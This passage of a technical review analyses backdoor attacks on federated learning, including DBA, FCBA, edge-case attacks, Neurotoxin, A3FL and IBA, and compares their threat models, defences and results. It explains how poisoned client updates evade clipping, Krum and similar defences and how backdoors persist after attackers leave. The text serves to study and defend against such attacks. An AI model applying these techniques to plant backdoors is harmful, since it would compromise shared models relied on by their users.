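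The FoolsGold test does not show that splitting the trigger helped the attack evade the defense. On the digits, DBA reached 91.55% success by round 30, while the single attacker was at 2.91%. But FoolsGold had given the single attacker its full weight of 1.00. The defense reduces the weight of clients that resemble one another, and a lone attacker has no accomplice. The single attack failed because nine honest updates diluted it. The four DBA clients kept almost their full weight, 3.98 in total, so they had about four times as much influence as the single attacker.

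On CIFAR-10, FoolsGold lowered the weights of the DBA clients to between 0.26 and 0.87, but their total of 1.82 was more than twice the single attacker's 0.79. Xie and colleagues attribute DBA's success to this larger total. To show that splitting the trigger defeats FoolsGold, they would have needed to compare DBA with four malicious clients that all used the whole trigger, which is the case FoolsGold was built for.

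The other defence was RFA, which replaces the average with an approximate geometric median. On Tiny-ImageNet, the single attack failed for at least 80 rounds under RFA while DBA succeeded. On the digits, the DBA clients' updates lay closer to the median, at average distances of 1.0 to 1.5, compared with 2.6 for the single attacker. The DBA updates may well be smaller because each has to teach the model only a quarter of the trigger, but four malicious clients among ten also pull the median towards themselves.

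DBA also did better than the single attacker against MultiKrum on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and against Bulyan on CIFAR-10. Both attacks did badly against MultiKrum on the digit and loan datasets, and both failed against Bulyan on every dataset except CIFAR-10. Xie and colleagues suggest that in simple tasks the honest clients' updates quickly agree on the right direction, so a malicious update stands out more.

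Heterogeneous data helped DBA against RFA and FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. According to the DBA paper, a poisoned update is harder to pick out when honest updates differ widely. FoolsGold's designers expected the opposite, since they relied on differences between honest clients to make the attackers stand out.

### Four clients or four pieces?

Even when the number of pixels is matched, DBA has four times as many poisoned updates and poisoned images and four times the weight in the average, which could affect the comparison.

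Suppose each piece of a trigger adds a score toward the attacker's label, and the network predicts that label once the total reaches 0.50. A malicious client trains until its own poisoned images score 1.00. If those images contain the whole four-piece trigger, each piece can score 0.25. If they contain only one piece, that piece has to score 1.00 alone. The example also assumes that the server takes the full average of ten clients, the malicious clients take part in every round, and honest training does not change these scores.

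| Score in the global model | One client, whole trigger | Four clients, whole trigger | Four clients, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trigger, after 1 round | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Whole trigger, after 2 rounds | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Whole trigger, after 7 rounds | 0.52 | 0.97 | 2.09 |
| One piece, after 7 rounds | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

The single attacker needs seven rounds to reach 0.50, and the four clients need two whether or not they split the trigger, so the backdoor starts working sooner only because of the extra clients. The last row shows the effect of splitting. Clients that share the whole trigger stop once the pieces work together, but a client that sees only one piece continues until that piece works alone.

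In this example, splitting the trigger also gives the whole trigger a higher score in later rounds. This depends on each piece adding to the score independently, but a convolutional network, which scans an image through small windows, may combine neighbouring pieces.

### 875 runs with matched attackers

Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with the whole trigger used by the same number of clients. They then ran that comparison in three versions. In the first, four malicious clients each use the whole trigger. In the second, the four clients use one piece each. In the third, only one of the four attacks, using the whole trigger. The data, the clients and the server's random selections are otherwise the same, so any two versions can be compared run by run.

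They split the data among 100 clients using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5, and the server averaged ten clients per round. Each experiment started from a clean trained model, and in the main experiments the attackers did not scale their updates. The attack lasted 200 rounds under random selection and 20 under forced selection, so the expected number of malicious updates was the same. The malicious clients then left, and honest clients trained for 100 more rounds. They ran each setting five times with different random seeds, for a total of 875 runs including extra datasets, defences and layouts.

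The table gives the success rate of the whole trigger, in percent, under random selection without a defence. The first figure in each cell was measured at the end of the attack and the second 100 rounds later. MLP is a simple fully connected network, and the other networks are convolutional.

| Data and network | One client, whole trigger | Four clients, whole trigger | Four clients, one piece each |
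|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 86.7 / 81.6 | 99.3 / 97.5 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| MNIST, small CNN | 41.5 / 18.4 | 92.0 / 67.3 | 36.0 / 29.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 63.9 / 62.3 | 97.8 / 96.1 | 99.4 / 98.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small CNN | 29.9 / 19.0 | 94.4 / 79.3 | 40.6 / 25.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5 / 17.2 | 87.0 / 53.2 | 86.4 / 43.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3 / 23.7 | 81.1 / 60.8 | 75.4 / 44.3 |

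Lian and colleagues found that adding attackers raised the success rate in every run of every setting where they measured it. The average gain ranged from 7.5 percentage points, in a setting where a single attacker already did well, to 83.4 points, in a test with 14 attackers.

Splitting the trigger among the same four clients had a smaller and less consistent effect. It helped slightly on the MLPs, as in the invented example, and made the backdoor fade faster on CIFAR-10. On the small CNNs it appears to hurt the attack by up to 56 points, but this was mostly because of how Lian and colleagues set the malicious clients' training length. They chose it by testing clients with the whole trigger, and clients with one piece often needed longer. When they chose the length for each version from the same options, the split trigger matched or slightly beat the whole one.

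When the split and unsplit versions were tuned equally, splitting the trigger changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. The 18.5-point gain came from a trigger layout other than DBA's. With DBA's layout, the largest gain was 12.5 points, on an MLP.

They also recreated DBA's scaled attack on CIFAR-10, with injections in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger had an average success rate 8.5 points higher than a single attacker that injected once, so DBA's reported advantage reappeared. But four clients with the whole trigger beat the single attacker by 22.8 points. The split trigger was 12.8 points behind those four clients, while one client that injected the whole trigger four times was only 6.1 points behind them, which puts it nearly seven points ahead of the split trigger.

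*BackFed*, which also gave both attacks equal shares of malicious clients, had likewise found the split trigger weaker.

### Pieces that work alone

Xie and colleagues describe the pieces as weak on their own. In one of their examples, the model still classifies a handwritten 4 correctly when the image contains any one of the four bars, but classifies it as a 2 when all four are present. On this account, the clients together plant one composite trigger that no single client has in full.

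Lian and colleagues measured the success rate of every combination of pieces. In models that learned from split triggers, the most effective single piece had a median of 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models that learned from the whole trigger. One piece alone reached a success rate of at least 80% in 19 of 60 split models. No model met a strict test for needing all four pieces, which required the whole trigger to succeed at least 80% of the time and every smaller combination no more than 20%. Splitting the trigger therefore mostly produces several triggers that partly work, rather than one that works only when complete.

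Researchers normally measure a defence's success with the whole trigger only, so a defence could pass the published test even if one bar still activated the backdoor. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers that used DBA to evaluate defences or as a baseline for new attacks. None reported results for single pieces, four did not say how many clients ran DBA, and eight did not say whether the server selected those clients at random.

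To test whether the danger was real, they applied three repair methods to backdoored CIFAR-10 models, using 100 clean images. Retraining alone left the backdoors in place, and so did fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that clean images rarely activate and then retrains the rest. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that forces a given answer and then trains the model to ignore it, weakened the backdoors but lowered main-task accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points.

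In these tests, no repaired model lost the whole trigger while keeping a single piece that worked at least half the time. But in one set of VGG-11 models, the best piece had a success rate of 23.3% after the repair, slightly above the whole trigger's 19.0%, so measuring only the whole trigger can understate what remains of the backdoor.

Splitting the trigger did not help the attacker get past the server's filters either. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Lian and colleagues tested MultiKrum, the clustering defence FLAME, and FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server computes from its own clean data. The attack's success rate was between 9.4% and 27.7% when four clients each used the whole trigger, and between 3.0% and 8.8% when each used one piece. All three defences also accepted a slightly smaller share of the malicious updates when the trigger was split. Lian and colleagues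 did not test RFA or FoolsGold, the two defences in DBA's main claim of stealth, so those two still lack a test with equal attackers.

### Pieces in the corners

Whether the split trigger beat the whole one depended on the trigger's layout. DBA puts its bars within a few pixels of one another. When Lian and colleagues moved the same bars to the four corners of the image, the split trigger beat the whole one in every run on CIFAR-10. After 100 honest rounds, it was 16.6 points ahead with ResNet-18 and 10.0 ahead with VGG-11. It was also ahead by 18.5 points on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 and by 2.6 on German traffic signs. Moving the bars raised the split trigger's success rate by 28.5 points but hardly changed the whole trigger's.

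The corner version was also harder to remove. After repair with Neural Cleanse, the split backdoor still worked 58.4% of the time, against 35.4% for the whole trigger in the same layout. Researchers who test a defence only against DBA's usual compact pattern are therefore using a form of the attack that is comparatively easy to defend against.

Xie and colleagues had reported the opposite. Pieces in the four corners gave low success on all three image datasets, and they suggested that a convolutional network could not connect pieces so far apart. Among other differences between the two sets of experiments, Xie and colleagues tested layouts with scaled updates, while Lian and colleagues mostly did not. The corner layout also failed on small CNNs in the 2026 tests. On the digits, it trailed the whole trigger by about 63 points at the end of the attack, and Lian and colleagues did not repeat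 that test with longer training. If pieces mostly work as separate triggers, the network doesn't need to connect them, which may be why distance did not hurt on CIFAR-10, but no experiment has yet settled the question.

Moving the pieces to the corners changes both their distance from one another and their distance from the edge, so the cause of the gain is unclear. Lian and colleagues designed both the corner tests and the scaled tests after seeing their main results, and they call this evidence exploratory. With five runs per setting, a simple sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625 even when all five results go in the same direction.

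The main finding about adding attackers has two other limits. Lian and colleagues never tuned the single attacker separately, which may have made it look weaker than it could be. They tested their version of *Neurotoxin* as a stronger single attacker, and it did no better than the plain one, though they warn that the original might. All the main experiments also used pixel patterns on images, plain averaging and clients whose data differed moderately, so they don't cover semantic backdoors or IID clients. These limits could change the size of the gain from adding attackers, but the gain is large enough that they are unlikely to reverse it.

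### Fourteen clients and every combination

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, extended the idea to make the backdoor last longer. Their full combination backdoor attack (FCBA) also cuts the trigger into four pieces, but gives each malicious client a different combination of one, two or three of them. There are 2⁴ − 2 = 14 such combinations, so the attack uses 14 malicious clients, each of which sends one scaled update. The data were split among 100 clients using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5.

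After 120 rounds of honest training, the whole trigger still worked 99.5% of the time on handwritten digits, compared with 64.6% for DBA. The rates were 79.5% and 70.7% on CIFAR-10, and 57.8% and 1.0% on German traffic signs. Both the backdoor and the main task performed much worse with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1.

The comparison again gives one attack more clients and more injections, with 14 of each for Liu and colleagues' attack and four for DBA, while the total number of trigger pixels is about equal. Liu and colleagues ran two controls for this, in which DBA made 14 injections with either four or 14 clients. Spreading the poisoning over more rounds made DBA's backdoor last longer, and so did using all the combinations. The effect of adding clients was unclear. They did not try 14 clients with the whole trigger.

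Lian and colleagues measured the effect of adding clients separately from the effect of giving them different trigger combinations, though with random selection and unscaled updates. On CIFAR-10, 14 clients with the whole trigger were 58.2 points ahead of one client after 100 honest rounds. Giving the 14 clients different combinations added another 9.1 points. On Fashion-MNIST, the corresponding gains were 83.4 and 1.9 points. The combinations seem to help, but much less than the extra clients. In a separate test, each of four clients trained on two neighbouring pieces of the trigger instead of one, and the backdoor on CIFAR-10 then lasted about as well as with the whole trigger. The combinations may therefore help because their pieces overlap.

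### Collusion and selection

| Question | DBA, repeated attack | DBA, scaled attack |
|---|---|---|
| How many clients? | 4 of 100, working together (3 of 51 for loans) | The same |
| Sure to be selected? | Yes, all of them in every round | Yes, each of them once, in rounds chosen in advance |
| Knowledge of the server | None beyond the training procedure | Roughly how much weight each update gets |
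| Knowledge of other clients | Nothing about honest clients; the attackers agree on the pieces beforehand | The same, plus the order in which they act |
| Data | Each client's own share of the heterogeneous data, with one piece of the trigger added | The same |
| Timing | In the image tests, once the model's accuracy has levelled off | Near convergence, one client after another |

DBA needs little communication among the malicious clients, since they only have to agree on a target label and on which piece of the trigger each one uses. An attacker who has infected four phones with the same app could build that division into the app. Four phones would be a much smaller share of clients than the 24% that Baruch and colleagues used.

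Getting the malicious clients selected is harder. Liu and colleagues criticise DBA's repeated attack for forcing their selection, because clients cannot change how the server picks them and a random draw would seldom keep choosing the same few. They prefer the scaled attack as more realistic, but it also needs the server to pick every malicious client, and FCBA has 14.

How unlikely that is depends on the size of the federation. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, it will take about 20 rounds on average to pick all of four malicious clients at least once, and about 31 rounds for 14. The FCBA attack on CIFAR-10 took 27 rounds, so its schedule is plausible for a federation of that size. If the server instead picks 100 of 80,000 phones, as in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' text experiments, four malicious phones would need about 1,700 rounds on average. By then, later training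 may have erased the effect of the first pieces. Xie and colleagues found that long gaps between injections weakened the attack on the digit and loan data, although gaps of up to 50 rounds made little difference on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet.

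## 2019–2023: norm limits, rare inputs and backdoors that last

Model replacement needs an update many times longer than an honest one, and in the 2018 image tests only the attacker had pictures with the backdoor feature. In 2019, Sun and colleagues limited the length of each update at the server and let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack. They found that the known attacks then mostly failed. *Attack of the Tails* responded a year later with backdoors in inputs that honest clients hardly ever see, and later attack papers concentrated on making a backdoor last after the attacker has left.

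### Misreading the 7s of thirty writers

In Sun and colleagues' experiments, each of the 3,383 clients holds about 100 images of digits handwritten by one person, so the clients differ in handwriting. The server picks 30 clients per round and takes the full weighted average of their updates. The attacker chooses some of the writers and wants the model to read their 7s as 1s. With 30 chosen writers, the backdoor covers about 300 images.

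This backdoor is hard to plant because thousands of honest clients hold correctly labelled 7s, and the 30 chosen writers may be honest clients too. If they are, at least one of them takes part in roughly one round in four and trains the model on some of the images under attack.

Sun and colleagues compared two kinds of attacker. With random sampling, the attacker controls a fixed fraction of the clients and the server draws at random from all clients. With a fixed frequency, one malicious client appears at regular intervals, set so that both attackers send the same number of updates on average. They tested 3.3% malicious clients (about 112 people, or one per round) and 0.33% (about 11 people, or one every ten rounds). Under random sampling at the higher fraction, about 37% of rounds would include no malicious client and about 26% two or more. When several appear together, they divide the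 scaled update.

The two attackers did about equally well, with the one on the fixed schedule slightly ahead. Sun and colleagues used the fixed schedule for their remaining tests, partly to give the attacker the advantage. The fraction of malicious clients mattered much more than the schedule. Even with no defence, the attack weakened once that fraction fell below 1%.

### What a length limit leaves the attacker

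The strongest attacker in these tests knows the server's limit M. With 30 equally weighted clients, the scaling factor is 30, so the attacker has to find a backdoored model within M/30 of the global model and then multiply the difference by 30. It finds this model with projected gradient descent, training as usual but pulling the model back whenever it moves beyond that distance.

| Limit M | Room for the backdoored model | Result with one malicious client in every round |
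|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | The attack succeeds |
| 5 | 0.17 | The limit alone does not stop the attack |
| 3 | 0.10 | The limit stops the attack, with almost no loss of main-task accuracy |

In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2, so even the strictest limit affected few honest clients. The backdoor also became harder to plant as the number of chosen writers rose from 10 to 50. A backdoor that covers more writers needs a bigger change to the model, which the limit prevents.

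With a norm limit of M = 5, Sun and colleagues stopped the attack by also adding a little random noise to the model. They call this weak differential privacy because the noise is too small to give a useful privacy guarantee. They give its size as 0.025, but call this a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another. The noise would be about six times larger if 0.025 is the variance. They offer no method for choosing the norm limit or the amount of noise.

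The results are good evidence that clipping stops this attack on this task. They are weaker evidence about attackers in general, and Sun and colleagues pointed out that an attacker with many rounds might have better strategies than repeating the best single-round attack. In one respect, though, their attacker is unrealistically strong, because it trains on a sample from the true distribution of everyone's digits, which they concede would be harder to get in practice. This makes the attacker's data nearly equivalent to IID data, even though the honest clients' data are heterogeneous.

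They did not test an IID split, but it would probably weaken this attack a little. If the server shuffled all the images among the clients, the 30 clients in a round would still hold on average 2.7 of the 300 images under attack, as they do when each writer keeps their own. But those 300 images would be spread more evenly, so over 90% of rounds would include at least one, compared with about a quarter of rounds under the split by writer. The attacker would face the same amount of correction, but fewer rounds without any.

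### Planes that no honest client has

*Attack of the Tails* accepts that clipping can largely stop model replacement, but argues that this depends on the choice of backdoor. An attacker does better with edge cases, which are inputs from the tail of the data distribution. A set of labelled examples is a p-edge-case set if every input x in it has probability P(x) ≤ p under the data distribution, for some small p above zero. The labels can be anything. The definition excludes p = 0 because inputs that could never occur are easier to detect.

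To check that a candidate input is rare, the attacker can run ordinary images through a trained network, record the values in its second-to-last layer, and fit a mixture of Gaussians to them, one per class. The attacker then computes how probable the candidate's values are under this mixture. Digits from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records were much less probable than ordinary test digits.

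The researchers built five backdoors in this way.

| Task | Clients (per round) | Data split | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 (10) | Dirichlet, 0.5 | Southwest Airlines planes become "truck" |
| Handwritten digits | 3,383 (30) | Dirichlet, 0.5 | 7s from the Swedish records become "1" |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 (10) | Dirichlet, 0.5 | People in traditional Cretan dress get an unrelated label |
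| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 (10) | Uniformly at random | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos becomes "negative" |
| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 (given as both 100 and 10) | Real users | Sentences about Athens end in an insult |

The tweets are split IID across clients, so edge-case backdoors do not need heterogeneous clients. The digits come from the same collection Sun and colleagues used, with the same number of clients, but are divided by a Dirichlet split instead of by writer. The two digit experiments therefore differ in the honest clients' data as well as in the backdoor.

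None of the rare examples appear in the datasets. The planes, for instance, are 245 photographs from an image search, shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 pictures. Their probability under the dataset alone is zero, which the definition rules out. They count as edge cases only if the distribution covers all the planes that users might photograph. That reading is reasonable, but it means that in the main experiments no honest client has data that contradicts the backdoor.

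### The reply to clipping

*Attack of the Tails* gives the attacker three levels of access. A black-box attacker only changes its data, mixing ordinary and edge-case examples. The second attacker also uses projected gradient descent to stay close to the global model. The third adds model replacement, which requires knowing how many examples the selected clients hold in total.

In the tests against defences, one malicious client took part every ten rounds, supplying 1% of all updates for the photographs and 0.33% for the digits. Sun and colleagues' attack had become weak at that level. The two attackers that control their training got past every defence tested, including clipping, Krum, MultiKrum, weak differential privacy and a server that takes a geometric median. Krum even helped them, as it had helped Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker. The black-box attacker got past clipping and the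 geometric median, which only slowed it down. Krum and MultiKrum rejected its updates on the photographs because unrestrained training on poisoned data usually produced a long update. On the tweets, only Krum rejected them.

These results do not contradict the earlier ones. Clipping limits how far one client can move the model in a round, and honest clients who have the correct labels then undo the small movement that remains. If nobody has the correct labels, the small movements can add up. The researchers tested this by giving honest clients some of the rare examples with correct labels. On all five tasks, the attack became weaker as the honest clients' share rose from none to half to 90%, though it was still fairly strong at half.

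For an edge-case backdoor, the ordinary data can be IID, as with the tweets, but the rare inputs cannot be distributed that way. If every client's data were a random sample from one pool that included Southwest planes, honest clients would hold most of those planes and label them correctly. The attack therefore depends on the attacker holding rare inputs that honest clients mostly lack, which is the easiest difference for an attacker to arrange.

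Sun and colleagues had also asked whether backdoors use a network's spare capacity. In *Attack of the Tails*, widening the image and tweet models made the backdoor easier to insert, and narrowing them made it harder. A server could use a smaller model for protection, but it would lose accuracy on the main task.

### Honest clients who look like attackers

A rule that rejects unusual updates will also reject honest clients with unusual data. One experiment tested this by dividing some of the Southwest pictures among the attacker, who labelled them "truck", and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. Krum never selected any of these eleven clients. MultiKrum occasionally accepted an honest one, but only when several of them were in the same round.

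They then repeated the test with IID data to rule out other differences between clients as the cause. CIFAR-10 was split evenly at random among 90 clients, all of whom took part in every round, and one honest client also had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum rejected both the attacker and this client, and the global model did badly on WOW planes. With no defence, the model learned both the WOW planes and the backdoor. So even in an IID federation, the case Krum's theory covers, Krum can reject an honest client that has rare data.

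Noise had a similar drawback. Adding enough to stop the backdoor lowered overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, and lowered accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes even more. Sun and colleagues had found that noise did little harm, but they measured accuracy on the whole test set, where a loss confined to a rare group would hardly show.

### Two arguments that backdoors are hard to rule out

*Attack of the Tails* also argues mathematically that a defender cannot expect to solve the problem in general. The first argument links backdoors to adversarial examples. It considers a fully connected network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and assumes that no layer's weight matrix has a norm above 1. It also assumes two things about the data:

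- For every edge-case input, some change of length less than ε makes the network give the attacker's label.
- At some layer l, the vectors that reach the layer from all the examples, ordinary and edge-case, are linearly independent.

Then there is a backdoored network that differs from the original only in the weights of layer l, and the size of the difference satisfies

‖W_l − W_l′‖ ≤ ε √|D_edge| / ρ_l

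|D_edge| is the number of edge-case examples, and ρ_l is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's input vectors. ρ_l is close to zero when those vectors are nearly linearly dependent.

The proof constructs the new weights from the adversarial examples. The altered version of an edge-case input produces an output at layer l that the rest of the network maps to the attacker's label. The new weights must produce the same output from the unaltered input and leave the output unchanged for every ordinary input. Each requirement is a linear equation in the weights. If the vectors are independent, the equations have a solution, and the smallest solution satisfies the bound.

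The theorem implies that a network with no possible backdoor of this kind has no adversarial examples on those inputs either. Nobody knew how to build such networks in general, so by this argument nobody could guarantee the absence of backdoors.

The independence assumption is very strong. A layer can receive only as many independent vectors as it has inputs, so covering the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take a layer with at least 50,000 inputs, and the last layer of the network in the CIFAR-10 experiments has 512. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that a client could get them into the global model through averaging. The accompanying lower bound is more useful in practice. It grows as the network's internal representation of an edge-case example gets closer to that of an ordinary one, which supports choosing inputs unlike other clients'.

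The second argument concerns detection. Suppose a defender has the finished ReLU network f and a function g that gives the right answers, and wants to know whether they agree on every input whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. *Attack of the Tails* proves that this is NP-hard by encoding 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, as a network. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can answer the question for every network. This is a worst-case result that counts any wrong answer as a backdoor, so it does not rule out tools that find the kinds of backdoor attackers actually plant.

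The other part of the argument uses two functions that agree almost everywhere. One is zero on all inputs, and the other is positive only in a small corner of the input space. Both functions are flat outside the corner, so gradients there don't point toward it. The proof sketch defines the corner as the inputs whose coordinates average at least 1/2, but half of all uniformly random inputs satisfy that. The argument works if the threshold is raised to 3/4. With 784 coordinates, the number of pixels in a small digit image, fewer than one random input in 10⁴² would then land in the corner. However, real photographs are not uniform noise, and an attacker needs a backdoor that somebody will trigger. The experiments are better evidence than either part of this argument.

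### Hiding in parameters that honest clients leave alone

A backdoor that survives clipping can still fade once the malicious clients stop taking part. *Neurotoxin* explains this with the example of a single parameter that the attacker has raised to a value the backdoor needs. Honest clients also use that parameter, so their combined update will push it back down in some later round, and the chance that the raised value has survived shrinks with every round.

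The attack relies on the observation that a small number of parameters account for most of the length of the honest clients' combined update. The malicious client therefore

1. takes the change in the global model over the previous round,
2. finds the few percent of parameters that changed most, and
3. trains on its poisoned data without altering those parameters.

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose the attacker's changes start with a total score of 1.00, and the backdoor works while the score is at least 0.50. Each round, honest training removes 30% of the attacker's remaining change in heavily used parameters and 2% in little-used ones. If the score is split evenly between the two kinds of parameter, the backdoor works for 6 rounds after the attacker leaves, compared with 34 if all of it is in little-used parameters.

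The attacker has to choose which parameters to change before it can see the honest clients' current updates, and the updates that matter will come from clients the server has not yet selected. The method therefore predicts the next round from the previous change in the global model, which is the attacker's only record of which parameters honest training changes most. The prediction can be rough because the attacker needs only the ranking of the parameters, whereas Bhagoji and colleagues' attacker tried to estimate the honest update itself.

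But the attacker needs two successive versions of the global model to compute the change. A malicious client that takes part in consecutive rounds has both, while a phone that the server selects once in hundreds of rounds receives only the current one and would have to get the previous one some other way.

### How much longer do the backdoors last?

*Neurotoxin* measures lifespan, the number of rounds from the attacker's departure until the attack success rate falls below 50%. The main experiments train a next-word model on Reddit text with 8,000 devices, ten per round. The backdoors make the model complete sentences about nationalities, skin colour or the roads in certain places with an insult. The table gives lifespans for the ordinary attack and for the same attack when it avoids the most active 5% of parameters.

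| Subject of the sentences | 40 rounds of attack | 60 rounds | 80 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | 11 → 67 | 18 → 110 | 44 → 197 | 55 → 235 |
| Skin colour | 17 → 70 | 25 → 105 | 78 → 123 | 108 → 173 |
| Roads | 18 → 54 | 63 → 147 | 124 → 235 | 159 → 173 |

The backdoor lasts longer in every comparison, but the advantage shrinks when the attacker has more time. After a 40-round attack it lasts three to six times as long, while after 100 rounds the backdoor for sentences about roads lasts less than a tenth longer. Blocking the attacker from changing too many parameters makes the backdoors less durable than blocking none. With 45% blocked, the three backdoors lasted 6, 1 and 16 rounds after an 80-round attack.

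The server clipped updates in all these runs, at the strictest limit that did not slow honest training. Clipping alone therefore does not remove a backdoor that an attacker has had 40 rounds to build. Adding weak noise cut the backdoor's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41 for *Neurotoxin* and from 17 to 13 for the ordinary attack. Noise disturbs all parameters equally, so it does relatively more damage to those that honest clients barely change. Another defence applies only the largest changes to the global model each round, which discards the changes that *Neurotoxin* makes. It weakened the attack but did not stop it.

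Results outside Reddit were mixed. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor that turns one ordinary class into another lasted 279 rounds, compared with 116 for the ordinary version of the attack. Main-task accuracy fell from 67.5% to 62.3% by the end of the attack, while with the ordinary version it fell to 65.2%, and it recovered afterwards. With GPT-2, a much larger language model, and on film reviews, backdoors were so easy to insert and so persistent that the method made little difference.

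The attacker participates more often in the experiments than the threat model implies. The threat model assumes that the attacker controls less than 1% of devices, and the 40 malicious updates are only about 0.2% of the 22,000 that the server receives during training. But the attacker sends one of the ten updates in every round of the attack. If the server selected devices at random, the attacker would need 800 of the 8,000 devices to average one malicious client per round. With 80 devices, the attacker would appear in about one round in ten.

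Two other tests come closer to this. When the attacker took part only in every other round, the backdoor's lifespan fell from 70 to 51 rounds, still well above the 11 of the ordinary attack. With one malicious device among the 100 in each round, the backdoor lasted 154 rounds, compared with 56.

*BackFed* points out that *Neurotoxin* trains and tests the backdoor on the same data, so the reported success rates may partly reflect memorised examples. Since the ordinary attack has the same advantage, the comparison between the two is more reliable than the individual rates.

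For the image tasks, *Neurotoxin* gives the number of devices but not how the images were divided among them, and no experiment compares IID clients with heterogeneous ones. IID data should make it easier for the attacker to predict which parameters honest clients will change, because each round's clients draw on the same pool and should rely on much the same parameters. It also gives every honest client correctly labelled examples of the attacked class. On CIFAR-100, where each device has fewer images of any one class, the ordinary backdoor lasted 943 rounds, eight times as long as on CIFAR-10. This suggests that honest clients' data may matter more to how long a backdoor lasts than which parameters the attacker uses.

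### Triggers computed from the global model

*A3FL* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the trigger instead of keeping it fixed. The malicious client takes the global model it has just received and changes the pixels of a small patch until the model gives the attacker's label to images that carry it. The client also trains a copy of the model to label those images correctly, as a stand-in for the most that honest clients or a defence could do to remove the backdoor. It keeps adjusting the patch to work on both models, then trains on partly poisoned data and sends its update. Unlike *Neurotoxin*, the attack prepares for a bad case instead of forecasting the honest clients' next update.

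The main tests used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, and a Dirichlet split with parameter 0.9. Malicious clients attacked only if the server selected them during the last 100 of 2,000 rounds, so a single malicious client had about ten chances. With one malicious client and clipping as the defense, the attack reached a 99.75% success rate, while the best of four other attacks, including DBA and Neurotoxin, reached 13.9%. With five malicious clients, the success rate was still above 80% after 1,000 further rounds.

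The stand-in model accounts for only part of this durability. After 1,000 rounds in a test with 20 malicious clients, the backdoor worked 84.7% of the time with the stand-in model and 69.0% without it.

*IBA* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues), presented at the same conference, trains a small network to draw a different, faint pattern for each image. One malicious client among 200 takes part every ten rounds, about twice as often as random selection would pick it. The client keeps its model close to the global one and prefers parameters that the main task rarely changes, combining the two earlier ideas. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 87.5% when the attacker left and 83.2% after 250 more rounds, while DBA's fell from 69.6% to 42.6% in the same test. Krum defended best on CIFAR-10, holding the basic attack to 27.1%, but the success rate rose to 66.0% when the attacker also limited and scaled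 its update.

Both attacks worked slightly better when clients had more similar data. Zhang and colleagues tried Dirichlet parameters of 0.09, 0.9 and 9, where the last is close to IID. Under clipping, the success rate was lower on the most skewed split but stayed above 60%. They explain that with skewed data, the attacker's images represent everyone's data poorly, so a trigger that works on them transfers less well. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues reported success rates of 83.3%, 85.6% and 88.9% for parameters of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. They describe the parameter inconsistently, at one point treating 0 as IID and 1 as fully non-IID, the reverse of a Dirichlet split. But main-task accuracy rose with the parameter, so larger values probably did mean more similar clients.

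### Is it still a backdoor?

A pattern computed to fool the current global model is an adversarial example, so it can cause misclassification before any backdoor exists. In the first phase of IBA, the malicious client sends only honest updates while its pattern network learns, and it starts poisoning once the patterns fool its clean local model 85% of the time. The patterns become fainter later, so the poisoning does contribute, but the headline success rates combine the effect of poisoning with that of the optimised pattern. Running the same patterns on a model trained without malicious clients would separate the two.

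Bagdasaryan and colleagues object to pixel triggers because an attacker who can alter the input hardly needs the training attack. The objection is stronger here because, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, their attacker has to insert the pattern digitally into each image before the classifier receives it.

According to *BackFed*, A3FL's published results also depend on a programming error. The code let poisoned images take pixel values outside the valid range, and the attack became significantly weaker once *BackFed*'s developers fixed the error. They did not blame the idea behind the attack, but the figure of 99.75% is probably too high.

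These attacks require more of the attacker in other ways. Several malicious clients have to communicate during training to agree on one trigger in each round, whereas DBA's clients could settle everything beforehand. A3FL's attacker needs no information about the server's rule. IBA assumes an attacker who understands the server and its defences thoroughly but cannot change them.

### The six questions for five attacks

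| Question | Length-limited attack (2019) | Edge cases (2020) | Neurotoxin (2022) | A3FL (2023) | IBA (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many clients? | 0.33% or 3.3% of 3,383 | One on a schedule, or 0.5% to 5% of clients | One per attacking round | 1 to 20 of 100 | 1 of 200 in the main tests |
| Sure to be selected? | Yes in the main tests; random selection gave similar results | Yes, every tenth round in the tests of defences | Yes, usually in every round of the attack | No, selected at random | Yes, every tenth round |
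| Knowledge of the server | The length limit and its own weight | None for the black-box attacker; the limits, and for scaling the total number of examples, for the others | The previous change in the global model | The current global model | The current global model and the defences |
| Knowledge of other clients | None | That they lack the rare inputs | Which parameters they changed most in the last round | None | None |
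| Data | A sample of everyone's digits, and relabelled 7s | Ordinary examples and relabelled rare ones | Poisoned examples like those in the test | Its own share of the data | Its own share of the data |
| Timing | Once the model has nearly converged | From a partly trained model | Late in training in most tests | Last 100 of 2,000 rounds | Repeatedly, from a partly trained model on photographs |

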